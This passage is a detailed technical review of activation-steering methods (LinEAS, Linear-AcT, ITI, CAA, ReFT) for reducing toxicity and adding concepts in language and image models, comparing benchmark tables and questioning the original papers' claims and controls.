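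| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.67 / 60.95 | 14.79 / 53.03 | 8.49 / 48.31 | 10.67 / 74.26 |
| Prompting | 13.65 / 60.96 | 14.81 / 53.18 | 8.51 / 48.23 | 10.65 / 74.23 |
| CAA, all layers | 19.30 / 37.67 | 23.52 / 26.86 | >1,000 / 23.14 | 12.83 / 48.58 |
| ReFT | 15.58 / 58.84 | 19.93 / 48.99 | 51.58 / 35.56 | 13.80 / 70.43 |
| ITI | 12.39 / 60.88 | 14.00 / 52.78 | 7.71 / 48.47 | 9.56 / 74.20 |
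| Linear-AcT | 13.88 / 60.09 | 14.78 / 52.43 | 8.67 / 47.71 | 10.77 / 73.56 |
| LinEAS | 14.10 / 59.97 | 15.46 / 52.22 | 8.38 / 48.13 | 10.83 / 73.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.70 / 60.78 | 15.38 / 52.56 | 8.67 / 47.76 | 10.68 / 74.08 |

CAA has the lowest TET toxicity on three of the four models, but it lowers MMLU by more than 20 points on every one. Independent fitting on the residual stream may explain this drop. Suppose toxic and non-toxic texts differ by a vector δ after the first of DeepSeek-7B's 30 layers, and later layers leave this difference unchanged. Independent fitting then adds δ at every layer. The stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift is 30δ, although a single δ would have closed the gap. Sequential fitting would add δ only at the first layer, because no gap would remain after that, so avoiding this failure does not require joint training.

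LinEAS clearly outperforms Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, where it cut TET toxicity to 4.02% against 7.76%, or about 95 fewer toxic completions among 2,546 prompts. The standard deviations between runs were 0.68 and 0.39 points, so with four runs the difference is more than nine standard errors. The differences on the other models are much less certain. On TET, LinEAS leads by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.65 points on Qwen2.5-7B, both little more than one standard error. Linear-AcT leads by 1.0 point on DeepSeek-7B, or nearly two standard errors. On RTP, LinEAS also has a fairly clear lead on Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference is fewer than four completions in a thousand.

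These standard deviations seem to include the effect of the choice of training sentences. The unsteered models' perplexity and MMLU scores do not vary between runs, but Linear-AcT's do. Its formula always gives the same maps for the same data, so the runs must have used different samples of training sentences.

On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by 0.67, while Linear-AcT left it unchanged, so part of LinEAS's lead may come from stronger steering. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of the damage steering does, because ITI lowered it on all four models. An edit that makes a model favour encyclopedia-like text can improve its predictions of Wikipedia sentences while making it worse at other things.

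Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues highlight that LinEAS cut toxicity by a factor of 5.5 on RTP for Gemma2-2B, the model where it did best. On TET, it cut toxicity by a factor of 3.3 for Gemma2-2B and by factors of 1.5 to 1.8 for the other three models.

### Both methods at the same positions

The main comparison applies Linear-AcT and LinEAS at different positions in the model. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tried each method on the normalisation layers and on the attention outputs, then reported results for the position that worked best overall for that method. Comparing the methods at the same position is a better test of joint training, because the maps then have the same form and number of parameters.

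| Position | Model | RTP: Linear-AcT | RTP: LinEAS | TET: Linear-AcT | TET: LinEAS | MMLU: Linear-AcT | MMLU: LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.75 | 1.07 | 25.51 | 12.70 | 57.66 | 59.97 |
| Normalisation | Gemma2-2B | 1.35 | 0.73 | 7.32 | 4.02 | 51.52 | 52.22 |
| Normalisation | DeepSeek-7B | 5.62 | 2.30 | 24.29 | 12.09 | 45.95 | 48.13 |
| Normalisation | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.77 | 1.88 | 20.57 | 15.39 | 72.21 | 73.56 |
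| Attention output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 13.88 | 12.03 | 60.09 | 59.53 |
| Attention output | Gemma2-2B | 1.60 | 2.10 | 7.76 | 8.78 | 52.43 | 53.27 |
| Attention output | DeepSeek-7B | 2.23 | 2.30 | 11.08 | 8.46 | 47.71 | 46.35 |
| Attention output | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.25 | 2.00 | 16.04 | 13.58 | 73.56 | 71.34 |

When applied to the normalisation layers, LinEAS gave lower toxicity and a higher MMLU score than Linear-AcT on all four models. Linear-AcT made DeepSeek-7B more toxic on both sets of prompts than it was without steering, while LinEAS cut its toxicity by 47% on RTP and 35% on TET. These results are the best evidence in the study for joint training, since stronger steering cannot explain better results on both toxicity and MMLU.

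ITI, which fits each layer independently, also failed on DeepSeek-7B's normalisation layers, where TET toxicity rose to 28.13%. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used a strength of 1 there but 0.5 on the attention outputs, so the higher strength may also have contributed.

With steering applied to the attention outputs, the method with lower TET toxicity had the lower MMLU score on every model. LinEAS was less toxic on three of them, but scored between 0.6 and 2.2 points lower on MMLU than Linear-AcT. On Qwen2.5-7B its perplexity was also higher, at 12.52 against 10.77. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS had more toxic completions but a better MMLU score. The two methods may simply have steered with different strengths. Testing both at several strengths could settle this by showing which is less toxic at the same MMLU score.

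Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues conclude that LinEAS is much more robust than Linear-AcT to the choice of layer. Their results support this on DeepSeek-7B and the two Qwen models, but not on Gemma2-2B. On that model, moving LinEAS from the normalisation layers to the attention outputs raised its TET toxicity from 4.02% to 8.78%, while Linear-AcT's hardly changed. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues had also found Linear-AcT fairly robust to the choice of layer on Gemma2-2B in their earlier experiments.

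Choosing the position by test results gives every method a slight advantage, but it does not explain the lead on Gemma2-2B. With maps on the normalisation layers, Linear-AcT's TET toxicity on that model would have been 7.32%, only slightly below the 7.76% in the main comparison.

### One label for two places in the network

The code released with *LinEAS* selects layers by name. The name pattern used in the toxicity experiment matches all 52 extra normalisation layers in Gemma2-2B, but only the normalisation layer before each MLP in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

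The number of maps therefore differs on Gemma2-2B, where LinEAS had about 240,000 parameters in the main comparison and Linear-AcT had 120,000, because there are only 26 attention outputs. The two methods had equal numbers of parameters on the other models, and LinEAS had a large lead only on Gemma2-2B. When both methods used the same 52 positions there, with equal numbers of parameters, LinEAS still had 4.02% toxic completions on TET, against 7.32% for Linear-AcT. The extra parameters alone do not explain the lead, though LinEAS lost it when restricted to the 26 attention outputs.

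The two positions also have different effects on the residual stream. Gemma2-2B adds the output of its extra normalisation layers directly to the stream, so the 52 maps edit everything the blocks add to it. In Qwen and DeepSeek, an edit to the MLP's input reaches the stream only after passing through the nonlinear MLP, and the attention output bypasses the map.

This may be why layer-by-layer fitting failed on the normalisation layers of DeepSeek-7B but not on those of Gemma2-2B. Linear-AcT matches the average inputs of each MLP, but it cannot later adjust a map that turns out to have a bad effect after the MLP. The earlier two-layer example, in which the model squares the first map's output, has the same structure. Placing maps on the MLP outputs of DeepSeek-7B would test this explanation, because those edits would go straight into the residual stream.

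Even the attention output is a slightly different position in Gemma2-2B than in the other models, because one of Gemma2-2B's extra normalisation layers comes right after it. That layer cancels any change that rescales all coordinates equally, whereas in the other models such a change reaches the residual stream.

### The lead shrinks with more data

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 sentences on each side, this time training LinEAS for 10,000 steps on random batches of 32. Each cell again shows the toxicity percentage on RTP, followed by that on TET.

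| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 1.60 / 15.50 | 0.30 / 2.68 | 1.77 / 10.70 | 2.33 / 18.18 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.95 / 11.61 | 1.07 / 6.08 | 1.42 / 9.39 | 1.65 / 13.60 |
| LinEAS | 0.90 / 12.56 | 0.95 / 3.46 | 1.70 / 9.49 | 1.52 / 13.92 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.67 / 3.93 | 0.50 / 1.68 | 0.90 / 1.95 | 1.50 / 5.28 |

On TET, Linear-AcT is ahead of LinEAS on three of the four models, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points. These differences are mostly within the noise, so the two methods are about level on those models. LinEAS is still clearly ahead of Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, but ITI does better than both. ITI also has lower perplexity than LinEAS on that model (14.65 against 15.82) and a higher MMLU score (52.0% against 51.3%). It fits every layer independently and uses a quarter as many parameters, so a good result on Gemma2-2B does not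 require joint training.

The preprint's caption for these results contradicts the table. According to the caption, LinEAS outperforms all other methods on TET "by a large margin" and has a better MMLU score than Linear-AcT on every model. In the table, its MMLU score is better only on DeepSeek-7B. The caption also gives Linear-AcT an RTP toxicity of 0.68% on Gemma2-2B, where the table has 1.07%, and describes it as struggling on the other models. The caption may have been written for an earlier table with Linear-AcT on the normalisation layers, where the method did well on Gemma2-2B and badly on the other models.

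Linear-AcT gained more from the additional data. Its TET toxicity fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points on every model, while the reduction for LinEAS ranged from 0.1 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B to 2.6 on DeepSeek-7B. LinEAS compared better with Linear-AcT when both had only 32 sentences, although joint training might be expected to overfit more on so little data because it adjusts more parameters together. Its main practical advantage in these tests is that it needs fewer examples.

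CAA also improved with 1,024 sentences but still damaged the models. Its MMLU score on Gemma2-2B rose from 26.9% to 46.4%, but its perplexity on DeepSeek-7B was still above 1,000. Even with a better estimate of the mean difference, CAA still adds it at every layer.

### Other differences between the two fits

Even at the same positions, LinEAS differs from Linear-AcT in more than the joint loss. Linear-AcT steers only activations within the observed range, which may leave many tokens unsteered, while LinEAS has no such restriction. A larger sample widens the range, which could explain part of Linear-AcT's improvement with 1,024 sentences.

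Linear-AcT's printed formula passes the target texts through the earlier maps. If its code does the same, the resulting errors come from this version of sequential fitting and are not evidence against sequential fitting in general.

A further difference is that LinEAS stops after a fixed number of steps, while Linear-AcT goes directly to the best fit. Consider a single coordinate whose source values average about zero and have variance σ², and ignore the effects on later layers. Gradient descent moves the scale towards its best value at a rate proportional to σ². In the 32-sentence experiment the learning rate starts at 0.1 and declines to zero over 1,000 steps, so the rates add up to about 50. The fraction of the original distance that remains at the end is then roughly

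e^(−100σ²)

If the sentence averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, the scale moves about 63% of the way from 1 to its best value. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it moves only 9% of the way. The shift converges almost completely in both cases.

LinEAS therefore leaves the scale near 1 at coordinates where the source values vary little, while Linear-AcT applies the full fitted scale everywhere. With 32 sentences the fitted scales are noisy, so changing the scale less may well help. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues found that utility fell after 10,000 steps and that 100 steps on Qwen2.5-7B reduced toxicity only mildly, and both results fit this explanation.

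A cleaner test of joint training would fit the layers one at a time, with the same gradient descent, learning rate and number of steps as LinEAS, and without the restriction to the observed range. Any advantage LinEAS still had would then have to come from adjusting the layers together. Running Linear-AcT at lower strengths would be easier, but it would be a less exact control because a single strength setting weakens every correction equally.

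### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The preprint's abstract describes LinEAS as "performing on par with far more involved finetuning approaches". With 32 sentences, this is true of RTP toxicity on the two smaller models, where LinEAS and reinforcement learning are about equal. On TET, LinEAS comes close only on Gemma2-2B. On the other three models, it leaves 1.6 to 2.4 times as many toxic completions as reinforcement learning, which mostly preserves utility at least as well. With 1,024 sentences, the ratio is between two and five on all four models. The conference abstract makes the weaker claim that LinEAS is "becoming competitive with oracle-dependent methods", meaning methods with access to the test classifier.

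The reinforcement learning baseline is trained on the same classifier score used to test it, so it may partly learn to write toxic text that the classifier misses. A second, independent judge would help distinguish this from a real reduction in toxicity. Absolute toxicity rates can depend heavily on the judge, as they did in the earlier Linear-AcT study, and a second judge could also help show whether the ranking of the methods does too.

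### Fitting time

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report the following times for fitting each method to 32 sentences:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| ITI | 4 seconds |
| Linear-AcT | 16 seconds |
| LinEAS, 1,000 steps | 564 seconds, or about 9 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,940 seconds, or about 1.7 hours |

LinEAS takes about 35 times as long to fit as Linear-AcT and a tenth as long as reinforcement learning. Nine minutes is little time to spend on a map that someone will use many times, and the steered model runs equally fast with either coordinate-wise map. However, a user could fit Linear-AcT at about 35 positions in the same time and keep the best one. Each candidate would need its own toxicity and utility tests, which may take longer than the fitting.

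LinEAS ran for ten times as many steps with 1,024 sentences as with 32. If each step took the same time, fitting took about an hour and a half, close to the time for reinforcement learning on 32 sentences. Linear-AcT's fitting time grows with the amount of text, so 32 times as many sentences should take about nine minutes. With 1,024 sentences, Linear-AcT and LinEAS gave similar toxicity on three of the four models, and Linear-AcT used about a tenth of the computation.

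### The later version of the results

Maiorca's thesis chapter, which draws on the conference paper, gives a later version of the 32-sentence comparison. The figures for LinEAS, Linear-AcT and ITI on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma2-2B match those in the preprint. The table does not include DeepSeek-7B, on which Linear-AcT and LinEAS had performed about equally.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B have changed in a way that favours LinEAS:

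| Qwen2.5-7B | RTP | TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT, preprint, attention output | 2.25 | 16.04 | 10.77 | 73.56 |
| Linear-AcT, preprint, normalisation | 2.77 | 20.57 | 11.64 | 72.21 |
| Linear-AcT, thesis | 2.72 | 21.64 | 11.42 | 72.18 |
| LinEAS, preprint | 1.88 | 15.39 | 10.83 | 73.56 |
| LinEAS, thesis | 1.95 | 14.95 | 10.91 | 73.67 |

LinEAS now leads Linear-AcT by 6.7 points on TET, compared with 0.65 in the preprint. Almost all of the change comes from Linear-AcT's worse score. The thesis states that Linear-AcT acted on the attention outputs, but its new row looks much more like the preprint's result for the normalisation layers. Until this discrepancy is explained, the larger lead is weak evidence that LinEAS is better when each method uses its best position.

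The thesis also replaces the reinforcement learning baseline with a stronger one, LoFIT-RL. LoFIT fine-tunes a small part of a model's internal representations, and LoFIT-RL trains it with labels from the classifier used in the test. On Gemma2-2B, LoFIT-RL reduced TET toxicity to 1.76%, compared with 4.02% for LinEAS, with almost identical perplexity and MMLU scores. It used about 110,000 parameters, fewer than half as many as LinEAS. LinEAS may therefore be limited mainly by its training signal, since matching activations provides less information about toxicity than the classifier's labels do.

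For Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia A100 processor, Maiorca reports fitting times of 37 seconds for ITI, 30 seconds for Linear-AcT, 500 seconds for LinEAS and 27,300 seconds (about seven and a half hours) for LoFIT-RL. By these figures, LinEAS takes about 17 times as long as Linear-AcT, half the ratio in the preprint. Maiorca also varied the number of sentences on each side from 1 to 1,024 with the same model, and found that LinEAS performed steadily with 32 or more. LoFIT-RL, with its settings held fixed, became unstable above 128.

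In a user study of the text completions, participants preferred LinEAS in 57.7% of cases, Linear-AcT in 18.4% and ITI in 11.7%. The fourth option was the unsteered model. This lead is larger than one would expect from most of the automatic scores, and it may reflect qualities of the text that neither the toxicity classifier nor perplexity measures. Maiorca does not state how many people took part or which models and positions the study used, so the result is hard to compare with the tables.

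All of these results come from the group that developed both Linear-AcT and LinEAS. The released code includes a command for rerunning the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment, which other researchers could use to start an independent check.

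## LinEAS with few neurons, two concepts at once, and images

In the toxicity comparison, LinEAS changed nearly every activation at its insertion points. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also tested how few activations it needs to change, whether two separately trained maps can work together, and whether the method can steer an image generator.

### Steering about 1% of the activations

To reduce the number of edits, they used the sparse group lasso penalty, which pulls scales towards 1 and shifts towards 0, and raised its strength γ from 0 to 0.1. They trained the maps for Qwen2.5-7B on 32 sentences per side with three random seeds. For each setting they measured the support, the share of activations that the maps still rescale or shift.

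With 1,000 training steps, the support could shrink to about 1% while toxicity stayed at the level of the full maps. In this model, 1% is about 1,000 edited activations per token, or roughly 36 per layer. Perplexity and MMLU both improved, but any gain had to be small because the full maps had raised perplexity by only 0.16 and lowered MMLU by 0.7 points. With 1,024 sentences, a support of 1% to 5% gave similar results.

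Sampling noise may explain why so few edits are enough. Means estimated from 32 sentences are so rough that, without a penalty, LinEAS shifts even coordinates where toxic and non-toxic text do not differ. Removing these shifts should do no harm. But the penalty depends on the raw size of an edit, so an edit may remain because the coordinate's values are large rather than because the coordinate matters for toxicity.

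The experiment doesn't show that joint training is needed to find the useful 1%. A layer-by-layer method with a similar penalty, or Linear-AcT with only its 1,000 largest corrections, might do as well. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues did not test either.

They did find some evidence that the surviving edits are meaningful. They trained maps for 94 concepts on Gemma2-2B and formed 83 pairs that people had rated for similarity. Similar concepts had similar maps, and a moderate penalty strengthened this correlation for both the shifts and the scales. Any reasonable method should give similar maps for similar concepts, because their example sentences overlap in content. The stronger correlation with the penalty is more informative, because it suggests that the penalty mainly removes noise.

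### Too few steps and too many

The earlier estimate of how slowly LinEAS adjusts its scales helps to explain why 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly and 10,000 damaged utility. For N steps, the fraction of the distance still left at the end is about e^(−0.1Nσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the source values at a coordinate. Without a penalty, the scale covers the following share of the way from 1 to its best value:

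| Steps | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 59% |

After 100 steps, the scales have barely moved, so the maps are close to plain steering vectors. This can't fully explain the result, because Mean-AcT reduced toxicity well without any scales. The shifts in different layers also have to adjust to one another, which probably takes more than 100 steps.

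After 10,000 steps, LinEAS has also changed the scales at coordinates where the source values hardly vary, so the maps fit more of the noise in the 32 sentences.

### Which layers the group penalty selects

The group part of the penalty can switch off whole layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues plotted each layer's share of the support in Gemma2-2B, averaged over maps that added one of five concepts to the text: day, night, elephant, football or fishing. With a strong group penalty, training repeatedly selected the same few layers. Among the normalisation layers after the MLP, these were at positions 14 to 16 when the maps edited few coordinates within a layer, and at positions 5, 8 and 9 when they edited many. The support was similarly concentrated in a few of the normalisation layers after attention.

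The agreement between concepts is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five maps started from the same generic sentences. The unweighted loss also favours layers with large activations, whatever the concept. Fitting other methods only at positions 14 to 16 would show whether these layers are useful for steering in general.

### Combining two separately trained maps

A user may want a story about an elephant that also involves fishing. Training a separate set of maps for every pair of concepts quickly becomes impractical, since 100 concepts form 4,950 pairs. Composition needs only one set per concept. At each insertion point, it applies the first concept's map and then the second's, so an activation z becomes T₂(T₁(z)).

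To test this, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues had the larger Gemma2-27B write 50 sentences for each of the five concepts and 50 about generic situations. They trained maps from the generic sentences to each concept, then combined the maps in pairs. For each pair, Gemma2-2B wrote 200 continuations of "Once upon a time", and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts were present. As a baseline, they prompted Gemma2-2B to include both concepts.

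| Average probability | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present, using its own map alone | 0.82 | 0.73 | – |
| A given concept present, both maps | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Both concepts present, both maps | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Linear-AcT was better at adding one concept but almost always failed to add two. The LinEAS figure of 0.73 is for maps trained without a penalty, and the figure of 0.19 is for maps trained with both parts of the penalty. Without a penalty, LinEAS produced both concepts with probability 0.16, so sparsity accounts for only a small part of its lead over Linear-AcT on two concepts.

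The two methods' samples for elephant and fishing also differ in quality. Only two of the 200 Linear-AcT texts contained both concepts, and those two were barely readable strings of phrases about water and a bull. LinEAS produced 25 texts with both concepts, including one in which a man fishing in a river gives a thirsty baby elephant a drink. But for night and football, some Linear-AcT texts were readable.

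### Why the order matters and the maps interfere

At a single coordinate, suppose the elephant map is 0.5a + 3 and the fishing map is 0.5a − 1. Applying the elephant map first gives

0.5(0.5a + 3) − 1 = 0.25a + 0.5

and applying it second gives

0.5(0.5a − 1) + 3 = 0.25a + 2.5

The order of the two maps affects the combined shift but not the combined scale, because the second map also rescales the shift that the first one added, here by half. Two steering vectors would give the same result in either order, since each only adds a shift.

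The example also shows one way the maps interfere. Each map alone halves the spread of the values, and together they reduce it to a quarter, narrower than in either target set. Shifts can also overshoot. If generic sentences average 0 at some coordinate and sentences about either concept average 1, each map adds 1, so applying both gives an average of 2 instead of 1. Later layers then receive activations unlike those their maps were trained on, and those maps may move the activations even further from the targets.

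Joint training doesn't obviously solve this problem, because it trains each concept's maps without applying the other concept's maps. Jointly trained maps might even combine worse, since they can depend on one another across layers. LinEAS may have done better because its maps are milder, if training again left many scales close to 1. LinEAS's lower success with single concepts fits this explanation. Combining Linear-AcT maps at half strength would be a simple test.

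Sparsity should make two maps less likely to edit the same activations. If each map edited a random 1% of the activations, only about one in a hundred of its edits would overlap with the other's. The real overlap is probably larger, because the group penalty tends to select the same layers for different concepts. Edits to different activations can also still interfere with each other in later layers.

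### How good is 19%?

Still, only 19% of texts contained both concepts. If each concept appeared independently in 52% of texts, 27% would contain both, so the lower figure suggests that one concept often displaces the other. This comparison assumes that 0.52 is the probability that a given concept appears, as the preprint defines it. One caption instead describes it as the probability that at least one concept appears, which would undermine the comparison.

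The lead over prompting is small, and Gemma2-2B is a base model. A model trained to follow instructions would probably respond better to a direct request. Another useful baseline would be a single LinEAS map trained on sentences that contain both concepts, which would show how much worse it is to compose two maps than to train one for the pair.

The judge checked only whether the concepts were present. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues do not report perplexity or MMLU for the combined maps, so any loss of general ability is unknown. Some of the judge's decisions were also lenient. It counted one text as containing both night and football, although the text mentions only a sunset.

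*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) notes that systematic evaluation of control over several attributes is still limited, so the 19% is hard to compare with other results. The experiment shows a large improvement over Linear-AcT at full strength but not a reliable way to combine concepts. Instead of separate maps, *Beyond linear steering* trains one nonlinear classifier for all the attributes and uses its gradients to steer the activations during generation. Another option is to make each map's strength depend on the input, as in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*.

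### Steering an image generator

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also applied LinEAS to DMD2, a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into an image. Most diffusion models remove noise over many steps, but DMD2 can do it in one. The researchers placed maps on its normalisation layers and trained them to produce five styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, sketch and watercolour. The source set was 32 ordinary image captions, and the target set was 32 captions with style tags added.

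They scored the images with CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same vector space. Similarity to the style prompt was 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for Linear-AcT, and both methods preserved the original image about equally well. Ten people each compared 100 sets of images and chose the image in each set that best combined prompt and style while staying close to the original. They preferred LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4% and ITI 12.4%. The preference is clear, but it comes from only ten people and 20 prompts.

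The conference version of the paper by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues changed the image experiments. According to an unsigned online summary, the new test removed concepts from images. LinEAS and Linear-AcT removed them equally well, with a similarity to the concept of 0.18 for both, but LinEAS preserved more of the original image (0.66 against 0.45). The summary lists the same three preference percentages next to these scores, but in the preprint they come from the study of styles, so it is unclear which task they describe in the conference version. The summary also repeats the preprint's figures of about 1% support and 19% joint success.

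The conference version also adds inverse maps, which turn a map for removing a concept into one for adding it. The inverse of ωz + b is (z − b)/ω, provided no scale is zero. With several layers, inverting each map may work well in practice, but the training procedure does not guarantee that it reverses the overall effect. In the earlier two-layer example, both source values at the second layer were 1. The inverted joint shifts take the target values 0 and 4 to −3.6 and 0.4 at the first layer, and to 18.9 and 6.1 at the second. The inverted sequential shifts give exactly 1 and 1 at the second layer.

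A later comparison with many more concepts is less favourable to LinEAS. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) fitted each method to 167 visual concepts on DMD2 and on a second one-step model, Nitro-1-PixArt. All methods used the same positions and data, and were applied at full strength. Higher scores are better in both columns for each model.

| Method | DMD2: original content | DMD2: concept | PixArt: original content | PixArt: concept |
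|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 0.204 | 0.440 | 0.213 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.355 | 0.322 | 0.391 | 0.265 |
| LinEAS | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.398 | 0.264 |
| Prompting | 0.446 | 0.262 | 0.416 | 0.261 |

On DMD2, LinEAS preserved the original content better but added less of the concept, so it may simply have steered less strongly. On the second model, the two methods were nearly equal. Several of the LinEAS researchers also worked on this study, so the less favourable result does not come from a rival group.

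The image experiments show that the same type of map and the same loss also work outside language models, in a network with a different structure and output. But Maiorca and colleagues point out that these maps suit global properties such as style and colour, because they make the same edit at every location in the image. They also suit one-step models, because activation distributions change between the steps of a longer process. The one-step image results provide little evidence about how the method handles errors in text generation, where a language model reads its own output at each step and an early error can affect everything that follows.

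### Truthful answers as a second language task

An experiment on TruthfulQA gives more direct evidence about language. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues trained maps from questions with false answers to questions with true ones and tested them on questions left out of training. The table shows how often the model gave the true answer the highest probability, followed by its MMLU score, both in percent.

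| Sentences per side | Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 30.2 / 61.0 | 21.2 / 53.0 | 37.8 / 74.3 |
| 32 | Linear-AcT | 27.2 / 32.1 | 24.9 / 27.6 | 32.2 / 59.2 |
| 32 | LinEAS | 32.3 / 60.3 | 24.2 / 52.1 | 40.1 / 73.9 |
| 1,024 | Linear-AcT | 32.9 / 60.2 | 25.7 / 51.4 | 42.6 / 73.8 |
| 1,024 | LinEAS | 31.8 / 60.4 | 23.8 / 52.4 | 39.6 / 73.9 |

With 32 examples, Linear-AcT severely damaged all three models, while LinEAS improved truthfulness with little damage. With 1,024 examples, Linear-AcT made every model more truthful than LinEAS did, with MMLU scores at most one point lower. LinEAS did not improve with the additional data. Linear-AcT acted on all the normalisation layers and LinEAS on only some, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the pattern resembles the toxicity results, where LinEAS also had its clearest advantage with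 few examples.

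## ReFT: maps trained on the model's output text

Representation finetuning (ReFT) trains its maps to make example responses more likely, whereas LinEAS training doesn't take the steered model's output text into account. ReFT places no condition on the activations. Researchers at Stanford introduced it in *ReFT* (2024) as a less resource-intensive alternative to fine-tuning a model's weights.

### Editing a few directions

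The main version, LoReFT, edits the residual stream with the map

T(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R has r rows, each as long as h. The rows are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Rh gives the current values of h along these r directions, Wh + b gives the new values, and Rᵀ adds the difference back into h. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

R T(h) = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

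so the edited activation has exactly the new values along the rows of R. The part of h at right angles to those rows stays the same. Training sets R, W and b.

For a rank-one example, suppose R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, −1), b = 4 and h = (2, 1). The current value along R is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the new value is 2 − 1 + 4 = 5. The map therefore adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to h, which gives T(h) = (3.8, 3.4). Both coordinates change, but the value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1 because the map moves h only along R.

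If W equals R, the map reduces to h + Rᵀb, which adds the same steering vector Rᵀb to every activation. If W is zero, the map sets every activation's value along R to b, replacing whatever the model stored there. In the example, the new value also depends on the part of h perpendicular to R, so the map mixes coordinates.

A rank-one map in Gemma2-2B has 4,609 parameters, one more than a coordinate-wise map. It changes the activation along a single direction instead of in every coordinate, but it can use all the coordinates to compute the new value. Training chooses the direction, so ReFT, unlike Linear-AcT, does not depend on the model's own axes.

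The formula comes from interpretability experiments. To test whether some directions carry a piece of information, researchers run the model on a second input, record its activation s, and replace Rh with Rs in the run on the first input. If the output changes to match the second input, the directions carry the information. ReFT replaces the copied value Rs with the learned value Wh + b.

### Training and early results

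Each training example has a prompt x and a desired response with tokens y₁ to yₘ. ReFT minimises the usual next-token loss,

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the steered model's probability for the correct next token, given the correct tokens before it. This one loss trains the maps at all the chosen layers, so this is joint training.

LoReFT edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, whereas LinEAS edits every token. LoReFT does not apply its maps to the response tokens, but the edits still affect the response because its tokens attend to the edited prompt tokens. The extra computation in LoReFT therefore does not grow with the length of the prompt or response.

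The 2024 experiments compared LoReFT with LoRA adapters. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT trained 0.03% as many parameters as the model has, and LoRA 0.8%.

| Test | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, accuracy | LLaMA-7B | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Commonsense reasoning, accuracy | Llama-3 8B | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | LLaMA-7B | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | LLaMA-13B | 51.1% | 49.6% |
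| Instruction-following, win rate | Llama-2 7B | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| Language understanding, average score | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 |

LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that an edit to the prompt's activations has less effect as the response gets longer. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT on commonsense reasoning, with 85.2% on Llama-3 8B.

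These models are now old, and the results matter mainly as history. They showed that small edits to activations could compete with weight training when examples were plentiful. The commonsense set had about 170,000 examples, and the smallest instruction-following run used 1,000. ReFT lost a good deal of utility in the toxicity tests, which used 32 sentences.

### Two separate choices

LinEAS and ReFT both train their maps jointly, but LinEAS fits them to activations and ReFT to text. These are separate choices, and they give four combinations:

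| | Fitted to activations | Fitted to output text |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, or one layer at a time | ActAdd, CAA, ITI, MiMiC, Linear-AcT | Single-layer steering vectors trained on text |
| All chosen layers together | LinEAS | ReFT, LoRA, the reinforcement learning baselines |

Comparing LinEAS with ReFT can't show the effect of joint training, because both use it. They also differ in the shape of their maps and the tokens they edit. A test of joint training has to compare methods in the same column but different rows, with the same maps, positions, data and optimiser. In the left column, this means comparing LinEAS with the layer-by-layer control suggested earlier. In the right column, it means comparing ReFT with a version that trains its maps one layer at a time on the text loss, freezing each before starting the next.

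The two tests would measure slightly different things. The text loss depends on the whole network, so training even a single map alone on it accounts for that map's effects on later layers, which fitting with Linear-AcT's formula does not. LinEAS's advantage may therefore come partly from accounting for these effects and only partly from adjusting the maps to one another.

The earlier two-layer example can separate these two sources. If the first shift, b₁, is chosen to minimise the losses of both layers while the second map is still switched off, its best value is 2.78. Fitting the second shift afterwards gives b₂ = −0.74 and a total loss of 7.6, compared with 17 for ordinary sequential fitting and 4.2 for joint training. In this example, counting the second layer's loss when choosing b₁ therefore provides almost three quarters of the gain from joint training. A layer-by-layer method with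 this kind of loss might also come close to LinEAS in a real model, but that remains to be tested.

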